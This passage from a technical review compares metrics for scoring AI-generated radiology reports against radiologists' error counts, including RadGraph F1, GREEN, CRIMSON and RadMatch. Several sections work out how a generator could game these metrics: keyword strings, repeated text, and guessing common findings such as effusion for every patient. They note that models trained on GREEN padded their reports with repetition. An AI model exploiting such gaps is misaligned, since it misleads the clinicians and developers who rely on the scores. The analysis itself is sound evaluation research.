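Jain, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *RadGraph*, wanted to capture the detail that 14 labels lose. Their scheme marks the medically relevant words or short phrases in a report, called entities, and gives each one of four types: anatomy, observation present, observation uncertain or observation absent. It then connects entities with three kinds of relation:

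- "Modify" links a description to what it describes.
- "Located at" links an observation to a body part.
- "Suggestive of" links an observation to the condition it points to, such as an opacity to an infection.

"Small left pleural effusion" contains four entities. "Small" and "effusion" are observations that are present, and "left" and "pleural" are anatomy. "Small" modifies "effusion", "left" modifies "pleural", and "effusion" is located at "pleural". In "No pneumothorax", "no" makes "pneumothorax" an absent observation but is not itself an entity. "Normal" and "clear" count as observations that are present, just as "effusion" does.

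Radiologists marked up 500 MIMIC-CXR reports in this way, and a neural network learned to do the same. Measured against radiologists' annotations, the network reached an F1 of 0.94 for entities and 0.82 for relations on new MIMIC-CXR reports, and 0.91 and 0.73 on reports from Stanford. The lower score for relations is partly due to the annotation scheme, since the radiologist benchmark for relations on the Stanford reports was only 0.745.

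Unlike word overlap, RadGraph ignores filler such as "there is" and "is seen" and counts a negation as a change in the finding. It also doesn't rely on a predefined list of conditions, as CheXbert does, so it can represent a hernia, a tube position or the side of an effusion.

### Three versions of RadGraph F1

RadGraph F1 is an F1 score on the two reports' entities. Delbrouck and colleagues defined three versions, which later software calls simple, partial and complete:

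- In the simple version, an entity matches if the other report contains the same words with the same type.
- The partial version also requires agreement on whether the entity has a relation that starts from it.
- The complete version requires the same relation to the same target.

Their model trained only by supervised fine-tuning scored 0.230, 0.202 and 0.153 on the three versions. An older version scores entities and relations separately and averages the results. Xu and colleagues warn that it may overestimate agreement in complex cases.

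The reference in the running example has eight entities: "small", "left", "pleural", "effusion", "pneumothorax", "heart", "size" and "normal". Candidate B has six. Five of them match, and the sixth, "effusion", has the wrong type because B reports it as absent. Precision is 5/6, recall is 5/8, and F1 is 0.71. The table comes from applying the published rules by hand, so the software might divide some phrases differently, particularly in candidate A.

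| Candidate | Entities | Matches (simple) | Simple | Partial | Complete | Clinician's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, wrong side | 8 | 7 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 | Reject |
| D, invented finding | 12 | 8 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | Reject |
| B, normal template | 6 | 5 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | Reject |
| A, faithful paraphrase | 9 | 3 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.12 | Accept |

The true report again ranks last. RadGraph labels "fluid" as an observation and "cardiac silhouette" as anatomy, but the score counts only exact word matches, and the reference contains neither term. Only "left", "pleural" and "pneumothorax" match.

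Checking relations does not help here. Candidate C has "right" instead of "left" modifying "pleural", which loses one match out of eight in every version. B and D also copy the reference's sentence structure, so the relations of their matching entities match too. The stricter versions lower only the paraphrase's score, because its words are connected differently. Naming the wrong side lowers the score no more than a harmless synonym does. The reference itself would also score 0.88 if "tiny" replaced "small".

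The actual software produces a similar result on an example in the documentation of Xu and colleagues, which contains two pairs of reports. In the first pair, the reference describes mild cardiomegaly with small effusions and atelectasis at the base of the lungs. The candidate describes nearly the same findings, but uses the phrase "mildly enlarged cardiac silhouette" for the cardiomegaly. The second pair is two identical reports. The average scores over both pairs are 0.72 for the simple version and 0.61 for the other two. Since the identical pair scores 1, the paraphrase must have scored about 0.44 on the simple version and 0.22 on the others.

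Newer metrics are designed to fix this. RaTEScore, for instance, matches entities by meaning and gives more weight to those that matter more for the diagnosis.

### Shared normal statements and keyword lists

RadGraph F1 gives every matching entity the same credit, whether it is "pneumothorax" or "size", so unlike CheXbert F1 it rewards shared normal statements. The candidate containing only the reference's two normal sentences, which scored 0.75 on ROUGE-L, matches four of the reference's eight entities and adds no wrong ones. It scores 0.67 on all three versions of RadGraph F1, nearly twice the faithful paraphrase's best score.

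Longer reports make this worse. Jain and colleagues ran their network on 220,763 MIMIC-CXR reports and found about 28 entities per report, 44% of them anatomy. Suppose four of the 28 describe a small left pleural effusion. A candidate report that omits the effusion but matches the other 24 entities scores 0.92, while one that reports everything correctly but uses different words for nine entities scores 0.68. In a mostly normal report, RadGraph F1 can penalise unusual wording more than a missed disease.

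Reversing a finding also lowers RadGraph F1 less than one might expect. In a test from Xu and colleagues' documentation, the reference is "No pleural effusion" and the candidate is "Pleural effusion". RadGraph F1 falls from 1.0 to 0.50, because "pleural" still matches and only "effusion" has the wrong type. BERTScore gives the same candidate 0.893, so RadGraph is clearly better at detecting the error, but it still gives half the maximum score to a report whose only claim is false.

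The score does not require proper sentences either. Guo, Tahir and Wang (2026), in *REVA-PO*, print a reference that describes clear lungs, no pleural effusion or pneumonia, a normal heart size and intact bones. They score two candidates against it:

| Candidate | RadGraph F1 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful paraphrase in normal sentences | 0.500 | 0.167 |
| String of keywords that begins "lungs lungs clear clear. pneumonia no no no effusion effusion no." | 0.750 | 0.029 |

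The string contains most of the medical words in the reference. The versions that Delbrouck and colleagues defined don't penalise repetition, because they compare sets, in which each item counts once. The paraphrase loses credit for "cardiac silhouette" and "osseous", where the reference has "heart" and "bony". BLEU correctly ranks the paraphrase above the string because it clips the counts of repeated words and checks word order.

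Guo and colleagues chose this single pair to explain why they prefer BLEU-4 as a training reward. It shows that RadGraph F1 can rank gibberish above a good report, but not how often a real model would produce such text. Delbrouck and colleagues had already warned in 2022 that a model trained on entity matches alone could learn to abandon grammar and pile up medical terms, so they combined their score with other training objectives.

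### When the two scores disagree

CheXbert F1 accepts any wording but records few details, while RadGraph F1 records more details but insists on the reference's words. They can therefore rank the same models very differently. Huang and colleagues compared ARIVE with six other models on MIMIC-CXR:

| Model | CheXbert micro F1, 14 labels | CheXbert macro F1, 14 labels | RadGraph F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
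| ARIVE | 0.603 | 0.437 | 0.271 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.535 | 0.428 | 0.200 |
| MedGemma-1.5 | 0.556 | 0.409 | 0.219 |
| MAIRA-2 | 0.526 | 0.407 | 0.214 |
| Libra | 0.537 | 0.395 | 0.228 |
| PriorRG | 0.537 | 0.391 | 0.270 |
| MLRG | 0.520 | 0.363 | 0.241 |

ARIVE leads in every column, but its training rewards included both CheXbert and RadGraph scores, so comparing the other six models is more informative. Of those six, Qwen3.5, a general-purpose model, has the best macro F1 and the worst RadGraph F1. PriorRG, a model built for radiology reports, has the best RadGraph F1 and the second-worst macro F1.

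Vocabulary probably explains part of this. A specialised model learns the phrases that radiologists at one hospital use, and gets RadGraph F1 credit for each one. A general-purpose model may name the right conditions in words that CheXbert can recognise but RadGraph F1 cannot match. But some of Qwen3.5's macro F1 could also come from over-calling rare findings, or it could lose RadGraph credit because it gets sides and sizes wrong. Separate precision and recall figures would help to test for over-calling, and radiologists could test both explanations by comparing the reports with the X-rays.

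## Language models as judges: GREEN and its successors

A large language model can in principle combine the strengths of CheXbert F1 and RadGraph F1 by matching "a little fluid" to "a small effusion" while also distinguishing "right" from "left". A language-model judge lists the differences between a candidate report and its reference, and a short program then turns them into a score. *GREEN* (Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the judge that most later ones are compared with.

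### How GREEN scores a report

Ostmeier and colleagues had GPT-4 compare 100,000 pairs of chest X-ray reports, each made up of a reference and a candidate. A report generator wrote a fifth of the candidates. The others were reports of random patients, reports that closely resembled the reference, and copies of the reference with sentences removed or details changed. The team then fine-tuned a smaller model, with about 7 billion parameters, to reproduce GPT-4's answers. A hospital can run this model on its own computers, which keeps patients' reports private. But the judgments of error it was trained on came from GPT-4, not from radiologists.

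For each pair, the model writes an explanation, a list of clinically significant errors, a list of insignificant errors and a list of matched findings. It sorts the errors into six categories:

- a finding in the candidate that the reference does not contain
- a finding in the reference that the candidate misses
- a finding in the wrong place
- a finding with the wrong severity
- a comparison with an earlier scan that the reference does not make
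- a missing comparison, where the reference describes a change since an earlier scan

The training prompt does not define "clinically significant" or give GPT-4 the patient's age or the reason for the scan. Its instruction to evaluate only findings that appear in both reports contradicts the first two categories.

A program extracts the counts from the model's text and computes

$$\text{GREEN} = \frac{\text{matched findings}}{\text{matched findings} + \text{significant errors}}$$

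If nothing matches, the score is 0. Insignificant errors do not affect it.

The paper prints one of GPT-4's answers. The reference describes faint shadows in the "upper middle right field" of the lungs and a doubtful one behind the heart. The candidate puts the first in the "upper dorsal right field". GPT-4 counted one significant location error and three matches, so the score is 3/4, or 0.75. Two of the three matches are normal statements: that the recesses beside the diaphragm are clear, and that there is nothing else to note. (GPT-4 did not mention that the candidate had also changed "faint" to "subpleural".)

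### Why matched findings dilute an invention

An invented finding lowers GREEN by an amount that depends on what else the report contains:

| Matched findings | Invented findings | GREEN | Plain error count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 9 | 3 | 0.75 | 3 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 | 1 |
| 0 | 5 | 0.00 | 5 |

An invented finding can do the patient the same harm however many other findings match. But matches count in both the numerator and the denominator of the fraction, so each one makes the error a smaller share of the total. A report with nine matches and three invented findings scores the same as one with three matches and one invented finding. A plain error count leaves out matches, so correct findings cannot offset an invented one.

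An easy match such as "no pneumothorax" can count as much as a correctly located tumour, and a repeated statement counts again if the judge model lists it again. *Revisiting LLM Adaptation for 3D CT Report Generation* (2026) gives an idea of typical match counts. Its better model had 253 more matched findings than a variant across 3,039 chest CT cases. This was a 1.43% improvement, which implies a total of about six matches per report. A report with six matches and one invented finding would score 0.86. The paper calls the gain clinically meaningful, but the total does not show how many of the 253 additional matches were abnormalities.

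The ratio also affects when a guess pays off. Suppose a report has m matches and e errors, so its score is s = m/(m + e), and the program could add a finding that the reference contains with probability p. If the program adds the finding, it gains a match with probability p and otherwise makes an error. If it stays silent, it makes an omission with probability p. On average, adding the finding changes the score by

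$$\frac{p - (1-p)\,s}{m+e+1}$$

This is positive whenever p is greater than s/(1 + s). For a report that would otherwise score 0.5, any finding with a probability above one third is worth asserting. With a plain error count, the threshold is always one half. GREEN's threshold is the same as F1's in the previous section, because both scores are built from matches, false findings and omissions.

Pleural effusion, for example, appears in 40.4% of the Stanford reports. At that rate, an image-blind program whose reports score below about 0.68 would raise its expected GREEN score by reporting an effusion for every patient, as long as the judge did not penalize it for omitting the side or size. When nothing else in the report matches, the score without the guess is 0, so any guess that might be right raises the expected score.

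Ostmeier and colleagues chose a ratio to reward what a report gets right. A plain error count gives the same result to a report with nine correct findings and one error as to a report with one error and nothing else. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?* that a count also partly measures length, since a report with more findings has more chances for error. Which of the two works better depends on the purpose. In *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation across Modalities*, Bologna, Wilkens and colleagues (2026) found that GREEN's error count tracked radiologists' error counts better than its score did, while the score better tracked their ratings of overall quality.

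### RadFact, CRIMSON and RadMatch

*MAIRA-2* (Bannur, Bouzid and colleagues, 2024) presents **RadFact**, which has no error categories and instead splits both reports into single statements. A language model decides whether the reference entails each candidate statement, meaning that the statement must be true if the reference is. Logical precision is the share of candidate statements that pass, and logical recall is the share of reference statements that the candidate entails. Inventions lower precision and omissions lower recall, so the two figures show which kind of error a program makes. But precision is a ratio, so a report with one invention among ten statements still scores 0.90.

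Bannur and colleagues acknowledge that RadFact does not weigh errors by severity. It also gives no credit for a partly correct statement, such as one that reports a pneumothorax but not its improvement. Because it checks one statement at a time, it cannot detect contradictions within a report.

**CRIMSON**, from Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues (2026), in *CRIMSON*, leaves out normal findings altogether. A language model (GPT-5.2 in the paper) lists the abnormal findings in each report and weights them by urgency, taking the patient's age and the reason for the scan into account. An urgent finding, such as a pneumothorax that is compressing the heart, has a weight of 1. One that changes treatment but is not urgent has 0.5, a minor one 0.25, and an expected one 0. Calcium in the aorta is expected at 75 and has no weight, but at 25 it may get 0.5. The basic score is

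$$S = \frac{C - E_{\text{false}}}{W_{\text{ref}}}$$

C is the credit for abnormal findings that the candidate reports correctly, E is the total weight of the findings it invents, and W is the total weight of the abnormal findings in the reference. A normal template scores 0 if the patient has an abnormality with nonzero weight, and 1 if not. Another formula keeps negative scores above -1.

Adding normal statements to a candidate report cannot raise its CRIMSON score. If a healthy patient's report contains an invented pneumonia with weight 0.5, CRIMSON gives the report -0.33 however many normal statements it includes. GREEN would give it 0.83 if five of those statements matched the reference. The same invention still lowers the CRIMSON score less when the reference lists many serious abnormalities, but that depends on the patient, and the program cannot change it.

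The rule for partial credit is oddly more lenient towards errors in urgent findings than in minor ones. A finding with weight w and one significant error of detail, such as the wrong side, earns w²/(w + 0.5). An urgent finding on the wrong side keeps two thirds of its credit, while a minor one keeps only a third. Baharoon and colleagues defend partial credit on the grounds that even a flawed mention directs the radiologist's attention to the problem, but this depends on a radiologist checking the image.

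CRIMSON's designers also wrote 30 small test cases, each with several candidates to rank. Three chest radiologists had agreed on the correct order for each case. CRIMSON ordered all 30 cases correctly, and GREEN ordered 10 correctly. GREEN failed all three cases on normal findings and all three on penalising false findings, but passed all three on location. Three cases per topic is very few, and the designers were testing their own metric. Still, GREEN failed in areas where its formula would lead one to expect failures.

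**RadMatch** (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into steps. A language model first extracts the findings from each report without access to the other, and labels each finding as critical, urgent, notable or routine. It then matches findings that concern the same abnormality in the same organ, even if one report affirms it and the other denies it. Finally, fixed rules and the language model grade each match on ten attributes, including side, size and certainty. The main score is the number of significant errors, which excludes errors on routine findings.

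Unlike CRIMSON, RadMatch keeps normal findings, because some of them answer the doctor's question. If a doctor orders a CT scan to look for a clot in the lung arteries, a report that leaves out "no pulmonary embolism" has a critical omission that CRIMSON would miss.

The table applies the four methods' published rules by hand to the running example. It assumes that the judge reads every sentence correctly, that the effusion and the pneumonia each have a CRIMSON weight of 0.5, and that RadMatch labels both as notable or higher.

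| Candidate | GREEN | RadFact precision | RadFact recall | CRIMSON | RadMatch significant errors | Clinician's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, faithful paraphrase | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | Accept |
| B, normal template | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 1 | Reject |
| C, wrong side | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 1 | Reject |
| D, invented finding | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1 | Reject |

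All four methods rank the true report first, unlike BLEU, ROUGE-L and RadGraph F1. The four methods differ mainly in how they score the other three reports. GREEN gives the image-blind template two thirds of the maximum score for its two correct statements of normal findings, and it ranks the report with the invented pneumonia second.

Another design leaves out the list of findings. In *ReFINE*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that GREEN's written explanations make its task harder and its scores less accurate. They trained a model on pairs of better and worse reports to output one number per error category, which are added to give the score. A low number for location indicates a location error, but not which finding is in the wrong place.

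### An audit and a padding test

Corbière and colleagues, most of whom work for the Paris company Raidium, had three radiologists review RadMatch's decisions on 60 pairs of reports, 48 from CT scans and 12 from chest X-rays. The radiologists confirmed 98.5% of the matching decisions and 93.6% of the errors that RadMatch had counted.

The reviewers agreed less with RadMatch about which errors matter. Of the 100 errors that RadMatch had called significant, they kept 75, downgraded 21 to insignificant and rejected 4. They also raised 10 insignificant errors to significant. RadMatch's main score depends on this distinction, so it tends to be too high, though for 88% of the pairs it was within one error of the corrected count. Each pair had only one reviewer, who saw RadMatch's answer first. The percentages therefore show how often reviewers accepted its decisions, and a radiologist working independently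 might have agreed less often.

RadMatch's separate steps mainly make its score easier to check. When Corbière and colleagues used a single prompt to ask the same language model for the number of significant errors, its answers agreed with radiologists' counts about as well as RadMatch's did. But a radiologist who sees only the total can't check how the model reached it.

In the paper's appendix, Corbière and colleagues tested whether padding a report improves its score. They added text in three ways to each of 200 candidate reports from ReXVal, a collection in which six radiologists had counted the errors. A higher score is better for GREEN, and a lower count is better for RadMatch, whose count here includes insignificant errors.

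| Added text | Mean change in GREEN | Mean change in RadMatch errors |
|---|---|---|
| The whole report again | +0.08 | +0.02 |
| Five generic normal statements | -0.06 | +0.08 |
| Three hedged abnormal statements | -0.32 | +2.33 |

Repetition raised GREEN scores although it added no information. If GREEN's model had counted every match and every error twice, the ratio would not have changed, so the rise suggests that the model counted repeated matches more readily than repeated errors. Models trained to raise GREEN scores have produced much longer reports, and most of the added length was repetition.

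Adding generic normal statements lowered the score, although the dilution argument might suggest that it would raise it. A statement dilutes an error only if the judge accepts it as a match, and the added statements were the same for every patient, so many probably had no counterpart in the reference or contradicted it. Normal statements that a program has learned to associate with a particular kind of report could do better, but the test did not include them. It also did not include repeating only the safest sentences, which would be the most direct way to exploit the ratio.

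### Two texts and no image

Like the older metrics, these judges never receive the image, so a real finding that the radiologist missed counts against the candidate report. Corbière and colleagues acknowledge that some of the findings RadMatch counts as unsupported may be real. Their audit could not show how many, because the reviewers compared the two reports without checking the scans.

A radiologist's review in the RadFact paper suggests that far more statements can be marked unsupported than are actually wrong. On a private collection of chest X-rays, MAIRA-2's logical precision and recall were both somewhat above 70%. A thoracic radiologist reviewed 20 of its reports and accepted 123 of their 135 sentences (91%) unchanged. The comparison is rough because it sets one reader's view of 20 reports against an average over the whole collection, and because RadFact also rejects statements that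 are only partly wrong.

The opposite mistake, giving credit for a guess, is harder to notice. Suppose two programs both write "small left pleural effusion", one because it detected the effusion in the image and the other because the phrase is common in reports on elderly patients. If the reference report contains an effusion, both get the same credit. Using a better language model as the judge would not fix this, because the programs differ only in how they produced the phrase.

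RadFact has an optional extension that comes closer to checking the image. If a program draws a box around each finding, RadFact checks whether at least half of the box's area lies inside the boxes that annotators drew for the matching statements. A lucky guess is less likely to pass because its location must also be right. But RadFact only compares the boxes and does not examine the image inside them.

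### How much depends on the judge model

Metrics with the same name can use different language models as judges. Xu and colleagues trained a smaller GREEN model than the original, using 50,000 additional pairs of reports that included CT, MRI and ultrasound. Other researchers give GREEN's prompt to general-purpose models.

Bologna and colleagues tested how much this choice matters. They gave GREEN's prompt to ten models and compared the scores with radiologists' quality ratings for 444 report passages from many kinds of scan. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings and runs from -1 (reversed) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Agreement ranged from 0.285 with Qwen3 30B to 0.449 with Claude Opus 4.6. Newer models were not always better, as GPT-5 reached 0.333 and the older, cheaper GPT-4.1 mini reached 0.420. Longer reasoning did not reliably help either,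 and Claude Opus 4.6 fell to 0.200 at the highest reasoning setting.

Changing the judge model can reverse the ranking of two metrics. FineRadScore, which has a language model correct the candidate report line by line, did much worse than GREEN on a set of chest X-ray reports when GPT-4.1 mini was the judge (0.173 against 0.332). It did better than GREEN when Gemini 2.5 Flash was the judge (0.378 against 0.319).

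Bologna and colleagues reworded, reordered and shortened the instructions of VERT, their variant of GREEN that asks the model directly for an overall score, and tau changed by at most 0.012. Changing the scoring method had larger and less predictable effects. When they gave the judge a written scale for converting errors into a score, tau was 0.445 with GPT-4.1 mini but 0.119 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, on the same half of the passages.

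RadMatch was steadier. Seven of the eight models that Corbière and colleagues tried agreed with radiologists about equally well, perhaps because fixed rules do part of the grading. The average number of errors they counted still varied:

| Judge model | Errors per report, chest X-ray | Errors per report, body CT |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.41 | 2.24 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.43 | 2.20 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.46 | 2.18 |
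| GPT-4.1 | 1.62 | 2.91 |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 1.33 | 10.97 |

The reports were the same in every row, so a program scored by GPT-4.1 would seem to make a third more errors on CT than one that wrote identical reports but was scored by Gemma. MedGemma, the smallest model, often failed to match findings on CT, which inflated its error count.

The same judge can give different answers for the same report from one run to the next. On body CT, RadMatch returned the same count in all four runs for 76% of the reports. CRIMSON returned the same score in all five runs for only 19%, although most of its changes were small. Both were more consistent on the ReXVal chest X-ray reports, where the figure was 99.5% for RadMatch and 62% for CRIMSON.

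Bologna and colleagues found that most combinations of judge model and prompt counted too many errors in reports with fewer than six and too few in reports with more. They also inserted one to three errors of a single type into reference reports. The judges found most of the invented findings but undercounted omissions when a report had more than one. A program that leaves out several findings may therefore be penalised less than it should, even under a metric that gives omissions and inventions equal weight.

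## How closely the scores follow radiologists' error counts

The running example can show how a metric fails, but not how often. To find that out, researchers have radiologists compare a few hundred candidate reports with their references and count the errors in each candidate. The researchers then check whether the metric's scores rank the candidates in the same order as the error counts, usually measuring the agreement with Kendall's tau.

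### How Kendall's tau works

Tau is calculated from pairs of candidates. A metric orders a pair correctly if it gives the candidate with fewer errors the higher score. Suppose a radiologist finds 0, 1, 2 and 4 errors in four candidates, and a metric gives them scores of 0.8, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4. Of the six possible pairs, the metric orders five correctly and reverses one (the first two candidates), so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

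If there are no ties, a tau of 0.5 means that the metric orders 75% of pairs correctly, and a tau of 0.2 means 60%. (Higher scores should go with fewer errors, so the raw value for a good metric is negative. Papers usually reverse the sign, and the figures below follow that habit.)

Error counts are small whole numbers, so ties are common. Most studies therefore use a version called tau-b:

$$\tau_b = \frac{N_c - N_d}{\sqrt{(N - T_e)(N - T_s)}}$$

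N is the number of pairs, N_c is the number in the right order, and N_d is the number in the wrong order. T_e is the number of pairs with equal error counts, and T_s is the number with equal scores.

In the running example, a radiologist would count no errors in candidate A and one each in B, C and D, if the wrong side counts as a single location error. Only the three pairs that include A therefore have a correct order. ROUGE-L orders all three incorrectly, and its tau-b is -0.71. GREEN orders all three correctly, but its tau-b is only 0.77 because it scores D above B and C, which have the same radiologist error count. RadMatch also orders all three correctly and gives B, C and D the same error count, so its tau-b is 1. A metric that outputs whole numbers therefore has a small advantage when it is compared with one radiologist's counts.

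### ReXVal, the first large test

Later studies have followed the approach of a 2023 paper in *Patterns* by a team at Harvard Medical School. The paper's dataset, ReXVal, is still the standard test for new metrics.

The team drew 50 examinations at random from the MIMIC-CXR test set and used the impression section of each report as the reference. They then searched about 185,000 examinations in the training set for the existing impression that scored highest against each reference, once for each of four metrics: BLEU, BERTScore, RadGraph F1 and CheXbert similarity, which compares CheXbert's output for the two reports as lists of numbers. This gave four candidates per reference and 200 in total, none of them generated by a program. The team chose high-scoring reports because random ones would have differed so much from the references that their errors would have been hard to count.

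For example, one reference report described low lung volumes, crowded blood vessels and atelectasis at the base of both lungs. BERTScore picked a report that mentioned the low volumes and the atelectasis, while RadGraph F1 picked one that left out the atelectasis.

Six radiologists counted the errors in every candidate, using the six categories that GREEN later adopted, and marked each error as clinically significant or not. They found about 1.6 errors per report on average. The team's first analysis gave these values of tau:

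| Metric | Tau, all errors | Tau, significant errors |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.500 | 0.496 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.463 | 0.459 |
| BLEU | 0.459 | 0.445 |
| CheXbert similarity | 0.457 | 0.418 |

The differences are too small to rank the metrics. Later calculations on the same reports, which Corbière and colleagues collected, gave 0.57 for RadGraph F1, 0.49 for BERTScore and 0.35 for BLEU, each with a margin of error of about 0.08.

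The errors in the reports that each metric picked as the best match are more informative. BLEU's picks contained 0.81 unsupported findings per report, of which 0.61 were clinically significant. The figures were 0.48 and 0.36 for BERTScore's picks and 0.43 and 0.30 for RadGraph F1's, so BLEU's picks had about twice as many significant unsupported findings as RadGraph F1's. CheXbert similarity's picks had 0.23 location errors per report, compared with 0.11 for BLEU's, as expected given that CheXbert's labels do not record location.

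The team also scored five report generators and a program that returned a random training report for every patient. BLEU and RadGraph F1 placed all five generators above the random program. BERTScore and CheXbert similarity did not, although BERTScore had the highest tau. A metric can follow radiologists' error counts fairly well on one set of reports and still fail to separate a program that uses the image from one that ignores it. Harvard Medical School's *How Good Is That AI-Penned Radiology Report?* called the existing metrics "good but not great" and noted that they did not reliably identify clinical errors.

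### RadCliQ

Since each metric missed different errors, the team combined them. RadCliQ is a linear regression that predicts how many errors a radiologist would count. The first version used two metrics:

$$\text{predicted errors} = 1.642 - 0.559\,z_{\text{BLEU}} - 0.526\,z_{\text{RadGraph}}$$

Each z is the number of standard deviations by which the report's score is above the average. The predicted number of errors is 1.64 for a report with average scores and 0.56 for one a standard deviation above average on both. Unlike the other scores, RadCliQ is better when it is lower. Later versions also include BERTScore and CheXbert similarity, as Tran and colleagues describe.

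The first version of RadCliQ explained 42% of the variation in error counts and had a tau of 0.522, slightly above BERTScore's 0.500. But the team measured this on the same 200 reports they had used to fit the weights, which inflates the result. A weighted sum also has the faults that its parts share. BLEU and RadGraph F1 both penalise paraphrases, so RadCliQ would too with any positive weights.

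### Newer and harder benchmarks

Four newer collections test the metrics on other kinds of reports:

- **RadEvalExpert**, from Xu and colleagues, has 208 references (148 findings sections and 60 impressions) with three candidates each. Three report generators wrote the candidates: CheXagent, MAIRA-2 and a model from the CheXpert Plus team.
- **RadPref**, from Baharoon and colleagues, has 100 references with two candidates each. Three cardiothoracic radiologists rated every candidate from 1 to 5 and listed its errors.
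- **MetricEval-BodyCT**, from Corbière and colleagues, covers 50 chest and 50 abdominal CT scans, with three candidates each. Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote the reference reports and planted between zero and seven errors in each copy. Two of four radiologists then read each candidate without knowing what the model had changed.
- **CTest-Metric**, from Sharma and colleagues, includes expert ratings of 175 chest CT reports by seven models. For each model, the team chose the 25 reports on which eight metrics disagreed most.

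The first four columns of the next table show values of tau, nearly all from Corbière and colleagues' comparison. The last column shows Spearman's correlation, which also compares rankings on a scale from -1 to 1 but usually gives larger numbers. For bell-shaped data, a Spearman correlation of 0.70 corresponds to a tau of about 0.51.

| Metric | ReXVal, all errors | RadEvalExpert, significant errors | RadPref, significant errors | MetricEval-BodyCT, significant errors | CTest-Metric, ratings (Spearman) |
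|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between radiologists | 0.81 | – | 0.77 | 0.40 | – |
| RadMatch | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.45 | – |
| CRIMSON | 0.65 | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.35 | – |
| GREEN | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.70 |
| RadCliQ | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.43 | 0.04 | – |
| RadFact | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.23 | – |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.57 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.53 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.39 | 0.06 | 0.26 to 0.35 |
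| BERTScore | 0.49 | 0.03 | 0.37 | 0.04 | 0.26 to 0.35 |
| BLEU | 0.35 | -0.03 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.26 to 0.35 |
| CheXbert F1 | – | -0.07 | – | – | – |

The language-model judges rank at or near the top on every benchmark. RadMatch leads on all four where it has been tested, and a newer judge model does not explain its lead on ReXVal. It scored 0.79 there with either GPT-4.1 or GPT-5.2 as the judge, compared with 0.63 for GREEN and 0.65 for CRIMSON, which also uses GPT-5.2. Corbière and colleagues were testing their own metric, but three of the four benchmarks came from other teams.

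Which metric does better can still depend on which radiologist judgment it is compared with. On RadPref, RadMatch follows the radiologists' error counts better than CRIMSON does. When the metrics are compared with the difference between the radiologists' ratings of the two candidate reports, both have a tau of 0.64, but CRIMSON has the higher Pearson correlation (0.82 against 0.76), which also reflects the size of the differences. RadMatch's use of whole numbers puts it at a disadvantage here, because it gave both candidates the same count in 26 of the 100 cases.

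### Why the values fall

RadGraph F1's agreement with radiologists' error counts falls from 0.57 on ReXVal to 0.01 on RadEvalExpert, and ROUGE-L's falls from 0.56 to 0.04. RadCliQ, whose weights come from ReXVal, falls from 0.61 to 0.11. A developer who chose a metric for its results on ReXVal could have picked one that gives almost no indication of which of a real model's outputs contain more significant errors.

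The two columns differ in several ways. ReXVal's candidates are short impressions written by radiologists, while RadEvalExpert consists mostly of generated findings sections. One column also counts all errors and the other only significant ones, but this is unlikely to matter much, because tau was almost the same for both counts in the original ReXVal analysis.

Xu and colleagues compared candidate reports for the same patient and found that none of the metrics they tested detectably followed the number of significant unsupported findings. GREEN came closest, with a tau of 0.08 and a margin of error that included zero. The metrics followed omissions much better, with CheXbert F1 reaching 0.50 and the 55-label version of SRR-BERT 0.51. For several years, then, the available metrics could partly detect omissions but could barely detect unsupported findings. The newest judges detect unsupported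 findings better. In Corbière and colleagues' tests on the same collection, RadMatch reached 0.41 and CRIMSON 0.36.

When patients are pooled, a metric can also get a good tau by giving low scores to reports on patients with many abnormalities, because every program has more chances to make mistakes on them. That does not help a developer choose between two reports on the same patient. When Corbière and colleagues compared only candidate reports for the same patient in RadEvalExpert, RadMatch's lead over CRIMSON shrank from 0.27 to 0.10.

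CT reports are harder still to score, partly because they are longer and contain more measurements. On MetricEval-BodyCT, GREEN reached 0.16 and the older metrics 0.10 or less. GREEN did better on CTest-Metric, at 0.70, but the CT reports in that test were an unusual sample, chosen because the metrics gave them conflicting scores. Two reviewers rated the reports, and only ambiguous cases got a second opinion. CRG, a score designed for CT that compares lists of abnormalities, correlated negatively with the ratings in the same test, which suggests that adapting a metric to CT is not enough if it still reduces each report to labels.

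### When a metric agrees better than a radiologist

On MetricEval-BodyCT, RadMatch's tau for significant errors (0.45) is higher than the agreement between two radiologists (0.40), but this does not mean that it judges reports better than a radiologist. Inconsistencies in both radiologists' counts lower their agreement with each other, so a program that is more consistent than a second radiologist can agree more with each of them than they do with each other, even if it misjudges some errors.

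The radiologists' figure is low mainly because they disagreed about which errors matter. They agreed much better on the total number of errors, with a tau of 0.69, clearly above RadMatch's 0.53. Claude had been told to plant only clinically significant errors, but the radiologists judged only 29% of the 1,582 errors they logged to be significant. Many of the planted findings were harmless additions, and the radiologists considered 71% of the unsupported findings insignificant.

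The total count is also fairly easy to predict. Corbière and colleagues compared the number of planted errors, as listed in the plan, with the radiologists' totals and found a tau of 0.70, the same as between the radiologists. On this benchmark, a program that only counted changes to the reference, without weighing their medical importance, would match a radiologist's total as well as a second radiologist would.

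### A pass-fail test and a study of PET scans

RadJudge, the set of 30 small cases of which CRIMSON passed all and GREEN 10, tests for specific mistakes instead of average agreement. The other metrics that Baharoon and colleagues tested did worse:

| Metric | Cases passed, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| CheXbert | 8 |
| RaTEScore | 8 |
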